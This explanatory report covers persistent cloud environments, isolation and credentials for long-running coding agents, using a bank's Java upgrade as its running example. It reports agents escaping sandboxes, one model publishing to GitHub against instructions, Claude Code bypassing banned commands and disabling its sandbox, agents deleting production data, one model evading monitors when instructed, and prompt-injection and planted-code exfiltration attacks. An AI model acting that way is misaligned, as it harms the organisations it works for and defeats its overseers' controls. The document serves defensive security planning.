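Customers have also lost some choice of models. Ona used to promote its platform as "model-agnostic" and told customers they could switch whenever a better model came out. By November 2026, Ona allowed new direct connections only to OpenAI, Bedrock and Bedrock Mantle, although customers with existing connections to Anthropic or Google could still edit them. Ona's current instructions also require AWS and Google Cloud runners to have access to OpenAI's models.

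## What does a persistent environment keep, and what can go wrong?

Ona keeps the files on an environment's disk when the machine stops, so an agent can continue working with them the next day, but it doesn't guarantee that running programs will be preserved. Keeping the files is enough for most coding work, though a crash can still waste a night of testing. A machine kept for days also develops problems that a fresh one doesn't have.

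A long task builds up five kinds of state. In the bank's Java upgrade they would be:

1. Files, such as the edited payments code. They survive a stop because a disk keeps its contents without power. If another machine takes over, it needs the same disk or a copy of it. Otherwise the agent has only what it pushed to GitHub.
2. Installed software, such as Java 25. This is on the disk too, but a setup script can also reinstall it on a blank machine.
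3. Running programs and their memory, such as the nine-hour test run. Stopping the machine ends them, unless something has first copied the memory to storage. DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026), a project at Columbia University, also counts background jobs and the settings of the open terminal here.
4. The agent's conversation and plan. Some products store these on the machine's disk and others on the provider's servers, where they survive even if the machine doesn't.
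5. Outside effects, such as the records that the tests add to the bank's test database. These survive everything, including attempts to go back. Restoring the machine as it was at noon leaves the database as it is now.

### How stopping, snapshots and saved memory work

When a cloud machine stops, its programs end and its memory is cleared. The disk remains, usually as a separate device that the customer keeps renting. On restart, the machine boots from that disk, as a laptop does after a full shutdown, and someone or something has to launch the programs again.

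Ona's *Dual disk environments* describes an Enterprise feature that puts the operating system on one disk and the workspace on another, so that the machine can be replaced. If the original machine is gone, Ona attaches the workspace disk to a new machine or creates a new disk from a snapshot. The new machine may have a different private network address, so a test database that accepts connections only from the old address would reject its connections.

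A snapshot is a record of the disk at one moment. To make one, modern systems usually mark the existing data as fixed and write later changes elsewhere, rather than copying the whole disk. This method is called copy-on-write. *Crab* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports measured disk snapshot times of 22 milliseconds or less.

Saving memory as well takes more care:

1. The system freezes every program so that nothing changes halfway through.
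2. It writes the contents of memory to storage, along with details such as which files each program has open.
3. It takes a snapshot of the disk while the programs are still frozen.
4. It lets the programs continue.

To restore the machine, the system puts the disk back, loads the memory, and only then lets the programs run. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains why the disk and memory have to match. If the system restores only the files, a running program still has file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. If it restores only the memory, the program works on files that have changed since that memory was saved.

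Some companies already sell persistent environments. Daytona's *Persistence* distinguishes stopping a sandbox, which keeps the files and clears the memory, from pausing it, which keeps both. A paused sandbox can resume with its web server still answering requests. Only Daytona's virtual machines can pause. By default, they pause after 60 minutes of inactivity, while its containers stop after 15.

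### What Ona guarantees, and for how long

According to Ona's *Persistent storage*, stopping and restarting an environment preserves everything on disk, including uncommitted changes and system packages. However, rebuilding the development container, for example after someone edits its configuration, keeps the repository but resets most other files to the original image. A library that Codex installed manually would disappear unless the team had set its folder to persist.

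Ona also stops machines that it considers idle. An organisation can cap the idle time at 30 minutes, one, three or eight hours, or set no maximum. According to Ona's *Environment timeout*, an Ona agent executing a task or an open SSH connection keeps the machine on, but a background build does not, even if it is using the processor heavily. If an agent started the nine-hour tests in the background and then ended its turn, a one-hour limit could switch off the machine with eight hours of testing left. For such cases, Ona provides a keep-alive command that sends a signal every five minutes while a chosen program runs.

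A stopped environment doesn't last forever either. On the Core plan, Ona archives it after three days without activity and deletes it four days later, according to Ona's *Archive & auto-delete*. If a developer stops an environment on a Friday evening and takes the next week off, Ona archives it on Monday, sends an email, and deletes it that Friday, before the developer is back. Enterprise customers have the same three-day default for archiving, but they can change it to anything from one to 30 days and can turn off automatic deletion. Users can restore an archived environment but not a deleted one. Ona never archives a running environment automatically, but an administrator can delete one at any time, and the user gets no notification, according to Ona's *Environment inventory*.

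These are reasonable terms for a two-day job. Ona recommends a fresh environment for every agent task and says that with prebuilt environments "persistence is not needed", but a task that runs for two days still needs its disk from the first day.

### How three other companies do it

Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers something close to Ona's design in early access. Railway's *Cloud agents* gives each agent a virtual machine whose disk lasts as long as the agent does and stores the conversation history. The company invites users to hand over a task and close their laptop, but by default, disconnecting puts the machine to sleep, which stops every program on it, including the agent. Starting the agent with the option `--keep-awake` lets it work overnight with no idle limit. The standard machine on the Pro plan costs about $11 for 20 hours.

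Files on Railway's disk could also become unreachable after a crash, when the user most needs them, because the user can't wake a crashed agent and has to create a new one.

Snowflake, a data company, keeps much less. In Snowflake's *CoCo CLI cloud sandbox*, the agent works in a container with one persistent folder, the workspace. When the session ends, Snowflake discards everything outside that folder. An agent upgrading a project to Java 25 would keep its code, but it would have to install Java 25 again in each new session if the standard container lacked it. The advantage is that every session starts from a clean system.

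Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps the conversation from an inactive cloud session but not the machine it ran on. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a session stops after an unspecified period of inactivity, and Anthropic then reclaims the virtual machine. When the user reopens the session, Anthropic provides a new machine and restores the conversation, but not commands that were still running in the background. The description of expiry doesn't mention uncommitted files, so a cautious user would have the agent push its work to GitHub before any long pause.

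### A crash at hour 20

Suppose the bank's engineer starts the Java upgrade at 9 a.m. on Monday. Codex begins the nine-hour test run at 9 p.m., and the physical server running the virtual machine fails at 5 a.m. on Tuesday.

With disk persistence, Ona starts another machine and attaches the workspace disk. Full snapshots would recover more, but only if the system had been taking them regularly, since a crash comes without warning. Suppose the latest snapshot is from 4:30 a.m., half an hour before the failure.

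| | Disk only | Disk and memory from 4:30 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Code and logs | Up to the crash, perhaps missing the last few seconds | Up to 4:30 a.m. |
| Java 25 and libraries | Still installed | Still installed |
| Test run | Starts again from zero | Continues from 7.5 hours |
| Conversation and plan | Available if stored on the disk or elsewhere | Up to 4:30 a.m., or later if stored elsewhere |
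| Test database | Holds eight hours of leftover test payments | Holds half an hour of payments that the restored tests haven't made yet |
| Tests finish | About 2 p.m. | About 6:30 a.m. |

Disk persistence saves all of Monday's edits, the valuable part, but loses eight hours of machine time. If the test software saved each result as it ran, Codex could skip the tests that had already passed and lose much less time.

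After either kind of recovery, the database still contains the tests' invented payments, because the tests stopped before deleting them. After a disk-only recovery, Codex has to delete these payments before it starts again. A full snapshot causes a worse problem, because the restored test program continues from 4:30 and creates payments that already exist. The better outcome is that the database rejects the duplicates and the tests fail visibly. If it accepts them, Codex spends the morning searching the Java code for a bug that isn't there.

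### How often is the disk enough?

Wu and colleagues tested this. They took tasks that agents could solve without trouble, crashed each one once at a random point, and compared ways of recovering. One set of tasks came from SWE-bench, where the agent repairs a real software project and only the final code change matters. The other came from Terminal-Bench, where the checks depend on the state of the whole machine.

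| What the system restored | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 9% | 8–13% |
| Conversation and files | 100% | 28–42% |
| Conversation, files and running programs | 100% | 100% |

The bank's upgrade ends in a pull request, so it resembles a SWE-bench task. Disk persistence should therefore be enough to get the right result eventually, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that sets up and runs servers.

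The tasks took only a few minutes, so the results don't show what accumulates over 20 hours. The main experiment also replayed recorded actions, so the agent couldn't notice a missing server and restart it. In a smaller test on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks, a live model given only the conversation made some repairs and solved 28 percent, against 6 percent in the replay. But with the files restored as well, it solved 34 percent, against 48 percent in the replay. Some of its attempted repairs seem to have made things worse.

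Saving everything can also slow tasks down. When Wu and colleagues saved the full state after every step, with 96 sandboxes sharing one server, tasks took up to 3.78 times as long, mainly because all that memory had to go through the same storage. Tasks that started over after the crash instead took up to 1.67 times as long. Their system, Crab, tracks what each step changes and saves only that. Up to 87 percent of steps changed nothing worth saving, and the total delay stayed under 2 percent.

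DeltaBox makes each save faster. Dong and colleagues report that it takes about 11 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 2 to restore it. When they ran software from E2B, a commercial supplier, saving took 1.07 seconds and restoring took 0.42 seconds. The difference matters a great deal for an agent that tries dozens of approaches and backs out of most of them, but a one-second pause is negligible for a bank that saves a machine once an hour.

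### Going back when the world has moved on

None of these methods reverses what an agent did to other systems. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that attempts this for an outside database by sitting between it and the agent. Before each change, the software stores the old values, and it logs how to reverse the change. To go back, it applies those reversals from newest to oldest and then restores the sandbox. In the paper's tests, this added 1 to 3 percent to task time, whereas conventional full snapshots of the sandbox alone added 20 to 59 percent.

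The prototype handles only database commands and rejects any it can't reverse. It also relies on nobody else changing the same data. It wouldn't have helped the bank at 5 a.m., because it records only changes the agent makes through its database tool, and the payments came from a test program with its own connection. Some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be reversed at all.

An agent can make this worse by repeating an action after a restore. Banks often protect against accidental double payments by giving each transfer a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent send money through a simulated bank, then restored it to a point before the transfer. In all ten trials, the agent sent the money again. An ordinary program would probably have reused the reference number, but the agent wrote a new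 one, so the bank treated the request as a new payment. Ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. Ten trials is a small number, but the explanation is convincing and doesn't depend on the particular model.

Restoring only part of the state can also be dangerous. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it is clean. If someone then restores the older files but keeps the newer conversation, the malware returns, but the agent still has a genuine record of a clean scan and may release the infected project.

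### What builds up on a machine that stays

Even if nothing crashes, a long-lived environment drifts away from its written definition. Say a test fails because a library is missing, and Codex installs it by hand. The tests then pass on that machine but fail for the colleague who reviews the pull request, because nobody added the library to the project's configuration. Citrix, which sells a competing kind of developer workspace, recommends putting lasting software into a fixed, versioned image for this reason. Ona's container rebuild is a useful check because it removes most of what isn't in the definition.

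Credentials can expire too soon or remain valid for too long. If the password for the test database lasts eight hours, Codex will need a way to get another before hour 20. Railway has a command that replaces Claude Code's login token when it stops working. A password that lasts a month avoids the interruption, but anyone who steals it could use it for up to a month. Snapshots prolong the exposure because they may contain copies of credentials from the machine. According to the documentation for Crabbox, a tool that saves and restores cloud machines, a Cloudflare snapshot can't be deleted and remains for 30 days after its creation or last use. The documentation recommends changing any password the snapshot may have captured.

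The worst thing a persistent environment can keep is an attacker's foothold. A web page with hidden instructions could lead Codex to install a tampered library. In a disposable container, the library disappears when the task ends. On a persistent disk, it remains even if a company archives the environment and reopens it a month later. Restarting the machine removes malicious software that exists only in memory, but a full snapshot preserves that too.

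### Rebuilding instead of keeping

All this is a good argument for not keeping the machine. Codex could push its code to a GitHub branch every hour, record every installation in the configuration files, and keep a short file of notes on what it has done, what failed and what comes next. After the crash at 5 a.m., it could download the code to a clean machine, install Java 25, read the notes and rerun the tests. It would finish only a little later than it would with the rescued disk, because the tests have to be repeated either way. Anthropic suggests a version of this for large jobs, which is to agree on a plan, commit it to the repository, and let the cloud agent work from it.

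Rebuilding the environment immediately exposes drift, provides fresh credentials and removes a tampered library, unless the configuration files already include that library. It doesn't remove hidden instructions that Codex has copied into its notes, so someone should review those notes.

The weakness is that the agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need. Some state, such as test data that took Codex three hours to generate, is also slow to recreate from a description. When Dong and colleagues restored agents by copying their files and replaying their earlier actions, it took 14.2 seconds on average, about half of which was the replay. Those tasks were short, and the replay takes longer for longer jobs.

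The bank can get most of both benefits by keeping the disk until the upgrade is finished and then running the tests once more on a clean machine before anyone merges the change. That takes another nine hours of machine time, but it would catch the library that Codex installed by hand on Monday.

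## What does isolation protect against, and where does it stop?

Isolation limits how far damage can spread from an agent's machine. It does much less to limit damage inside that machine or in the systems the agent has permission to use, and there can be many of those when the agent runs inside a bank's network.

### Three ways an agent can do harm

While upgrading the bank's payments service, Codex could make a mistake, such as deleting a configuration file that looks unused. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents' side effects, found agents removing the wrong file because they hadn't checked which other files depended on it. On file-management tasks, agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of runs. They often still appeared to finish the job, so a check of the end result would miss the damage.

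Prompt injection is an external threat. If an attacker hides instructions in a Java library's documentation and Codex follows them, it can be doing what the attacker wants without malfunctioning.

The remaining danger is overreach, in which the agent pursues its assigned task by means that nobody allowed. For example, if the tests need a password that Codex doesn't have, it might find another engineer's password in an old file and use it. No attacker is involved, and Codex has understood the task correctly.

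*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured overreach on harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious junk and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Claude Code deleted everything. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overreached in 5.4 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the agent and the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5 percent.

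Every scenario contained a trap, so these rates don't predict what happens in an ordinary office. Neither does the 19.5 percent that *SNARE* (2026) reports across 20 combinations of agents and models, since its method generates scenarios meant to bring out this behaviour. A bank can learn more from Qu and colleagues' comparison of requests with and without a statement of what the agent was allowed to touch. Removing that statement raised Claude Code's rate from zero to 17.1 percent. It is therefore well worth writing the limits into the request, but nothing on the machine enforces them.

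### Why long runs make harm harder to catch

In a long run, a mistake has more time to get buried under later work. If Codex deletes the wrong file at 11 a.m. and the full tests don't start until 9 p.m., ten hours of work may depend on the error. The reviewer then has to find one bad deletion among hundreds of changes in the pull request.

An agent is more exposed to prompt injection on a long task. During a two-day upgrade, it may read hundreds of files, web pages and error messages, and an attacker needs only one malicious instruction among them to work.

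The best evidence of overreach comes from OpenAI's own staff. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on said to post them to GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

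OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs. It concluded that checking one action at a time is no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence has a result the user would never have approved.

People can't fill this gap by approving each command. Before Codex had a sandbox on Windows, according to OpenAI engineer Wiesen, users there had to either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything unchecked. An engineer who has gone home for the night can't approve commands, which leaves only the second option. A sandbox makes that option less reckless because it blocks some actions whatever the agent tries.

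### What each layer contains

**Process restrictions** are the innermost layer. A program can open a file or network connection only by making a request to the kernel, called a system call, and process restrictions determine which requests the kernel refuses. The Linux vendor Red Hat describes a version with three parts. Landlock limits which files a program can open, seccomp limits which kinds of system call it can make, and a network namespace gives it a separate network that may have no outside connection. OpenAI says Codex also uses seccomp on Linux.

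Isolation separates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine. The agent can still damage or delete files in the project folder, because it has to write there to do its job. When Codex runs locally, its sandbox makes the folder that holds the project's Git history read-only, so an engineer can usually recover a deleted file if someone committed it. Git wouldn't have restored the passwords in Qu and colleagues' scenario, because teams normally keep passwords out of it.

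**Containers** share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape. Even if the program can't escape, everything inside the container is exposed to it. Codex's process restrictions sometimes don't work inside a container, and in that case OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex with full access. It warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

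**Virtual machines** are harder to escape because each has its own kernel. Ona gives every agent its own virtual machine, which works well for a bank with one agent working on payments and another on mortgages. But OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, which also recommends virtual machines, points out that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available in its environment. If Codex has a password that lets it delete records from the test database, it can empty that database without leaving its virtual machine.

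**Separate cloud accounts** draw a wider boundary. The bank could keep its agents in one AWS account and live payments in another. By default, permissions in the first account give no access to the second, so even an agent with full control of its own account couldn't delete a real payment. Qu and colleagues mention that in 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with a backup on the same storage volume. A backup in an account that the agent couldn't reach would probably have survived. Within its own account, an agent can still delete whatever its permissions cover or run up a large bill. Any connection the bank opens between the two accounts also weakens the separation.

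**Limits on outbound traffic** control where data can go. They are the most useful defence against data theft because they still work after an attacker has fooled the agent. The usual method is an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. OpenAI (2026) uses one for its own staff's Codex sessions, and a person or a reviewing agent has to approve unfamiliar destinations.

The rules also have to be specific enough to tell one repository from another. The bank must allow GitHub, where its code is stored, but anyone can open a GitHub account. A rule that allows connections to GitHub's servers would therefore also let Codex send the payments code to a stranger's repository. Red Hat describes a second kind of rule that checks individual web requests, including the page address. Such a rule could allow the bank's repositories and block all others.

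OpenAI calls one of the checks in Codex's local filter "best-effort" and advises companies that expect DNS attacks to add controls at a lower layer. A bank that runs the agent in its own cloud already has such a layer in its firewall. But the firewall can't stop Codex from deleting every record in the test database, because that doesn't require sending anything outside the network.

The earlier Codex cloud was separate from the bank's internal systems, which made it less useful but also protected them. Ona runs the agent in the bank's own cloud, next to the systems the bank most wants to protect, and gives the bank better tools for limiting it. But according to Ona's *Introducing Veto*, network separation does not address "what an authorized agent does once inside".

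### What Veto enforces

Veto is Ona's attempt to control some of what happens inside the environment. It runs in the environment's kernel and blocks chosen programs from starting. In June 2026 Ona still offered it only in early access. According to Ona, the current version works like this:

1. An administrator adds a program to the list, for example `curl`, a common tool for sending and fetching data over the web.
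2. Veto finds the program in the environment and computes a SHA-256 hash of its contents. This is a fingerprint that, for practical purposes, no file with different contents will share.
3. Whenever any process tries to start a program, the kernel computes that program's fingerprint and compares it with the list.
4. If the fingerprint matches, the kernel refuses to start the program. Administrators can also choose to let it run and record the event, which is a sensible way to test a rule first.

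Veto identifies banned programs by their contents, so it blocks a copy of `curl` renamed `report-tool`, which would get past a ban based on names. Veto also covers every process in the environment, whereas Ona's older list of banned commands checks only what Ona's own agent tries to run.

Ona says it built Veto after an experiment in which Claude Code worked around its own list of banned commands and then turned off its sandbox to finish a task. Ona had a product to sell when it published this, but the account fits what OpenAI saw in its own model.

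Ona's *Veto* says the model "cannot bypass or disable it". Ona's *Security & Governance for the next era of software*, a marketing page, claims "100%" resistance to renaming, links and wrapper scripts. These are the company's own claims, and its detailed instructions describe limits. If an internal error prevents the kernel from computing a program's fingerprint, the program runs. If the contents of a banned program change, perhaps in an update, Veto makes a "best effort" to notice and fingerprint the new version.

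Policy changes are also a problem for long tasks, because a running environment keeps the policy it had when it last started. If the bank's security team bans a program on Monday afternoon, Codex can keep using it until someone restarts the environment, and a restart would end the nine-hour test run.

The marketing page also describes control over files, network connections and memory. The current instructions for Veto cover only programs and explicitly exclude ports, files and data. Ona had planned to add the other controls in the quarter after the launch. An earlier version of its documentation also listed a feature called Datawall as "coming soon", which Ona said would detect confidential data leaving over the network. The current Veto page doesn't list it. For now, a bank should treat Veto only as a way to block programs and rely on its own firewall for the network.

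### Why a permitted program is still a problem

Blocking `curl` does little if the agent has other ways to send data. Java programs can also open network connections, and the bank can't block Java because the agent needs it for the upgrade. Blocking the command shell isn't sensible either, since Ona warns that this can make the environment unusable.

The more basic problem is that the same program, used in the same way, can do good or harm. After the 5 a.m. crash, Codex had to delete the leftover test payments from the database. Suppose it gets one date wrong in the command and also deletes records that another team needs on Wednesday. The correct deletion and the mistaken one would use the same database program, with the same fingerprint, to reach the same server over a connection the bank has allowed. They would also make the same kinds of system call. The mistaken deletion is wrong because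 the bank's engineers didn't want those records deleted, and no file on the machine records what they wanted in a form the kernel could check.

Finer permissions would help. For example, a credential could let an agent delete records from only one table, but the agent could still delete the wrong records in that table.

Someone or something has to judge the purpose of an action, before or after it happens. OpenAI says ordinary security logs record that a process started or a file changed, but that investigators have to work out why. Codex's logs can also include the user's request, the approvals and the results of each tool. Those logs would help the bank find out on Wednesday what went wrong, but they wouldn't restore the records.

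### How often does prompt injection work?

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested prompt injection attacks on Cursor in five development scenarios, and they succeeded between 66.9 and 84.1 percent of the time.

Models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 resisted 42 percent of test attacks planted in search results and other tool output, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 91 percent. On a newer test with an automated attacker, the figure rose from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI also trains its models against automated attackers of this kind, which may inflate the result.

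An agent that resists 99.79 percent of attacks is still vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying. If each attack has an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is about 19 percent. The same calculation gives 98 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside firm that specialises in attacking AI systems, ran a test that allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt worked in an estimated 27.0 percent of scenarios against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reports 2.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on a Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, though the two companies' models may not have faced identical attacks.

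How well a model resists attacks also depends on where it runs. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but on a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Codex now operates desktop applications too, so coding tests don't cover everything people use it for.

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the bank's situation. They took 20 real code repositories and planted code in them that would send a secret to an outside server. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four kinds of everyday task, about 480 times each. Because the attack uses planted code rather than planted instructions, the agent only has to run the code.

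| Task | Runs in which the secret got out |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

Codex was least resistant to attack when running tests, which it does for most of the bank's upgrade. Zhu and colleagues think this is because agents inspect setup files but run test files. Claude Code was the most resistant agent they tried, but it too was least resistant when running tests.

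Codex was more exposed to the attack when it did more work. In one repository, a full request led it to make 52 tool calls and reach the planted code. With a very short request, it made 37 calls and stopped before reaching that code, though it was no more careful. This was one case, but shorter requests also lowered the attack's success rate overall.

Zhu and colleagues also gave Codex written security rules. Codex then gave warnings more often, but the rules didn't clearly reduce the attacks' success rate, partly because a warning could come after the code had run.

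### How much do limits reduce the harm?

The agents in Zhu and colleagues' test ran without restrictions, and an attack counted as a success only if the secret reached the outside server. A firewall that blocked that server would have stopped all of these attacks, including the ones Codex never noticed. But real attackers might send the data through a destination the firewall allows, and the test doesn't cover code that destroys files instead of stealing them.

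*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) measured the effect of limiting permissions when several agents repair software together. When all the agents shared one list of permitted actions, planted attacks succeeded in 33 of 75 runs. When each agent had only the permissions its role required, the number fell to 3. The agent that ran the tests, and so read the planted text, couldn't change the source code, which was a separate agent's job.

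The model was still easy to fool under the stricter limits, since agents attempted the attack in 34 runs, but the limits stopped most of those attempts from working. The agents finished 68 of 75 repairs, only slightly fewer than the 72 they finished with no restrictions.

In the bank's upgrade, Codex both reads the test results and edits the code, two powers that this experiment kept separate. The bank could split the work between two agents in separate environments, but running Codex in a single virtual machine wouldn't separate those powers, however well isolated the machine is.

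### When the agent pushes against the boundary

Overreach has become less common in OpenAI's newer models, after an earlier increase. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In a later test of what models do after hitting a barrier such as an "access denied" message, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19 percent. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that would probably have stopped some of the attempts.

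OpenAI also simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval or gave an automated process broader permissions than the task required. Granting excess permissions is a concern for isolation because an agent that can hand out permissions can weaken the limits on whatever runs next.

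OpenAI's main addition for long runs is a monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with this and other new safeguards in place, the safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Unlike a firewall, a monitor can try to judge what an agent is working towards. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its internal monitors when instructed to, so the bank should keep the firewall.

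In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had announced the Ona deal the month before, so the break-in can't explain its decision to buy. The GitHub episode probably happened earlier, because OpenAI had paused that model, built new safeguards and restored access several weeks before 20 July. OpenAI may therefore have known during the negotiations that a persistent agent could get out of a sandbox, but it didn't give this as a reason for the purchase.

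## How does an agent get into company systems without holding too much power?

An agent needs a network route to a company system and a credential that the system accepts. Running Codex in the bank's own cloud provides the route. The credentials the bank gives Codex determine what it can do after it connects, but the safest kinds of credentials don't work with every system.

### What the Java upgrade has to reach

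Codex can't upgrade the payments service with the code alone. It also needs other systems, and each one adds a way to do damage:

| System | Why Codex needs it | What could go wrong | A narrower grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | To read and change the service | Codex changes another team's code | One repository, with no right to merge |
| Package store | To download the bank's own Java libraries | Codex publishes a tampered library that other teams install | Downloads only |
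| Test database | To run the tests | Codex deletes records another team needs | A separate database for each task |
| Issue tracker | To find out why old code looks odd | A bug report contains an attacker's instructions | Read access to one project's issues |
| Fraud-checking service | To test a payment from start to finish | A test freezes a real account | A test copy of the service |

The risks are worse in combination. If Codex can only read the issue tracker, a malicious bug report can't do much. If it can also read the payments code and send data out of the network, the same report could lead to theft. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) makes this argument about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and others like it. It calls them "insecure by default" because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop.

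Network access and permission are separate controls. CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's documentation for the new Codex Cloud, notes that allowing a domain makes it reachable but doesn't give the agent a credential or any rights there. The bank can therefore let Codex contact the package store while giving it an account that can't publish packages.

### Putting the secret in the environment

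The simplest way to give Codex a password is to put it where programs on the machine can read it, usually in an environment variable. Ona's runner puts secrets into environments when they start.

This works with almost any system, because a program can present the password just as it would on an engineer's laptop. But Codex can also read the password. It might print the password in an error message, which the harness then sends to the model provider, or copy it into a settings file that ends up in the pull request. OpenAI warns developers using its Agents API that keeping the original in a secure store doesn't prevent this.

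The earlier Codex cloud avoided the problem by removing secrets before the agent started, which caused trouble for people whose programs needed them. One user wrote on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, that their Python program called several AI models and needed the keys for as long as the container ran.

### Adding the secret on the way out

The new Codex Cloud has a better answer for that user, which it calls a network secret. Suppose Codex needs to call the issue tracker:

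1. The program in the environment receives a placeholder, a meaningless string, instead of the real key.
2. It sends its request with the placeholder in it.
3. A proxy checks whether the request is going to a destination allowed for that secret.
4. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A stolen placeholder is useless to an attacker. Other companies offer similar protection. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes network secrets that Claude Code sessions can use but not read, and E2B's *Injecting secrets into requests* describes a proxy that adds stored secrets to outgoing HTTPS requests.

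The method works only if the proxy can parse the traffic. According to CodeReport Global, OpenAI documents the substitution only for HTTPS on its standard port, 443. That covers most web services, including the AI models the forum user wanted to call, but not a typical database. The bank would therefore probably have to put its test database password in an environment variable, where Codex could read it.

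Hiding a key also doesn't stop Codex from misusing it. If Codex follows malicious instructions in a bug report to delete every issue in the tracker, the proxy will attach the real key to those requests too. To prevent this, the key must not have permission to delete issues.

Shared environments can also expose credentials. In the new Codex Cloud, a team prepares an environment once, and each new task starts from a copy. If an engineer logs in to the package store during setup, the login may leave a token in a file. Once the engineer publishes the environment to the whole workspace, every colleague's task could start with that token. CodeReport Global advises people to inspect the prepared files and shared credentials before giving others access. Secrets in a personal vault aren't shared with colleagues, but people have to remember to put them there.

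### Making the credential narrow and short-lived

A scoped credential limits what Codex can do, whether or not Codex can read it. For the upgrade, the bank could issue a GitHub token that works for one hour in one repository and can propose changes but not merge them.

The token's time limit mostly protects against theft. It doesn't stop Codex from making a mistake while the token is still valid, so the limits on resources and actions matter more for an agent working unattended.

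OpenAI's Agents API has one such limit. When a customer supplies the machine, the program that runs commands there needs a key, which the agent's code can read. But OpenAI restricts that key to connecting environments, so anyone who stole it couldn't use it for any other API action. The customer's more powerful application key stays elsewhere.

In May 2026 the password manager company 1Password released a connection for Codex that issues these credentials. Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026) write in *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI’s Codex* that it issues them when a task needs them and limits them to that task. They say that agents' credentials today typically sit in settings files, scripts or the code itself, where they are easy to steal and hard to audit.

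Narrow credentials also offer much less protection if agents share a machine. OpenAI's *self hosted* guide warns that agents in the same environment can reach the same files and credentials. If one agent has a token for payments and another has a token for mortgages, each agent can effectively use both tokens.

### Letting the machine prove what it is

With cloud identity, the environment doesn't have to store a password for each system. It proves which project it belongs to, and the cloud gives it a temporary credential. This is usually done with OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another with a signed token.

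Suppose the payments tests need a file of invented transactions from the bank's Amazon storage:

1. In advance, a bank administrator sets AWS to trust tokens signed by the platform that runs the agent. The administrator also writes a rule that environments for the payments project may read this one file.
2. When the tests need the file, a program in the environment asks the platform for a token.
3. The platform knows which project the environment belongs to. It writes a short statement containing its own name, the intended recipient (AWS), the project and an expiry time, then signs it with a private key.
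4. The program presents the signed token to AWS.
5. AWS uses the platform's public key to check the signature. A forged or altered token would fail here. AWS also checks the recipient and the expiry time, and compares the project with the bank's rule.
6. If everything matches, AWS returns a temporary credential that can read the file and do nothing else.
7. The program downloads the file. If it needs access again after the credential expires, it requests a new token.

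Arderne's *Workload identity (OIDC)* (2026) describes a working system like this at Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers. Its signed tokens expire after five minutes. Each token identifies the organisation, project and environment, so test and production machines can have different permissions. Customers revoke access by changing the rule at the receiving service. hoop.dev's *The simplest way to make GitHub Codespaces OIDC work like it should* describes the same exchange between GitHub's remote workspaces and AWS or Microsoft's cloud.

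Temporary credentials suit a two-day job well because the environment can keep renewing them, so nobody has to leave a month-long password on the disk. But Codex can use each credential until it expires and can usually request another. An attacker who controls the agent has all the access the rule allows until someone changes the rule or stops the machine.

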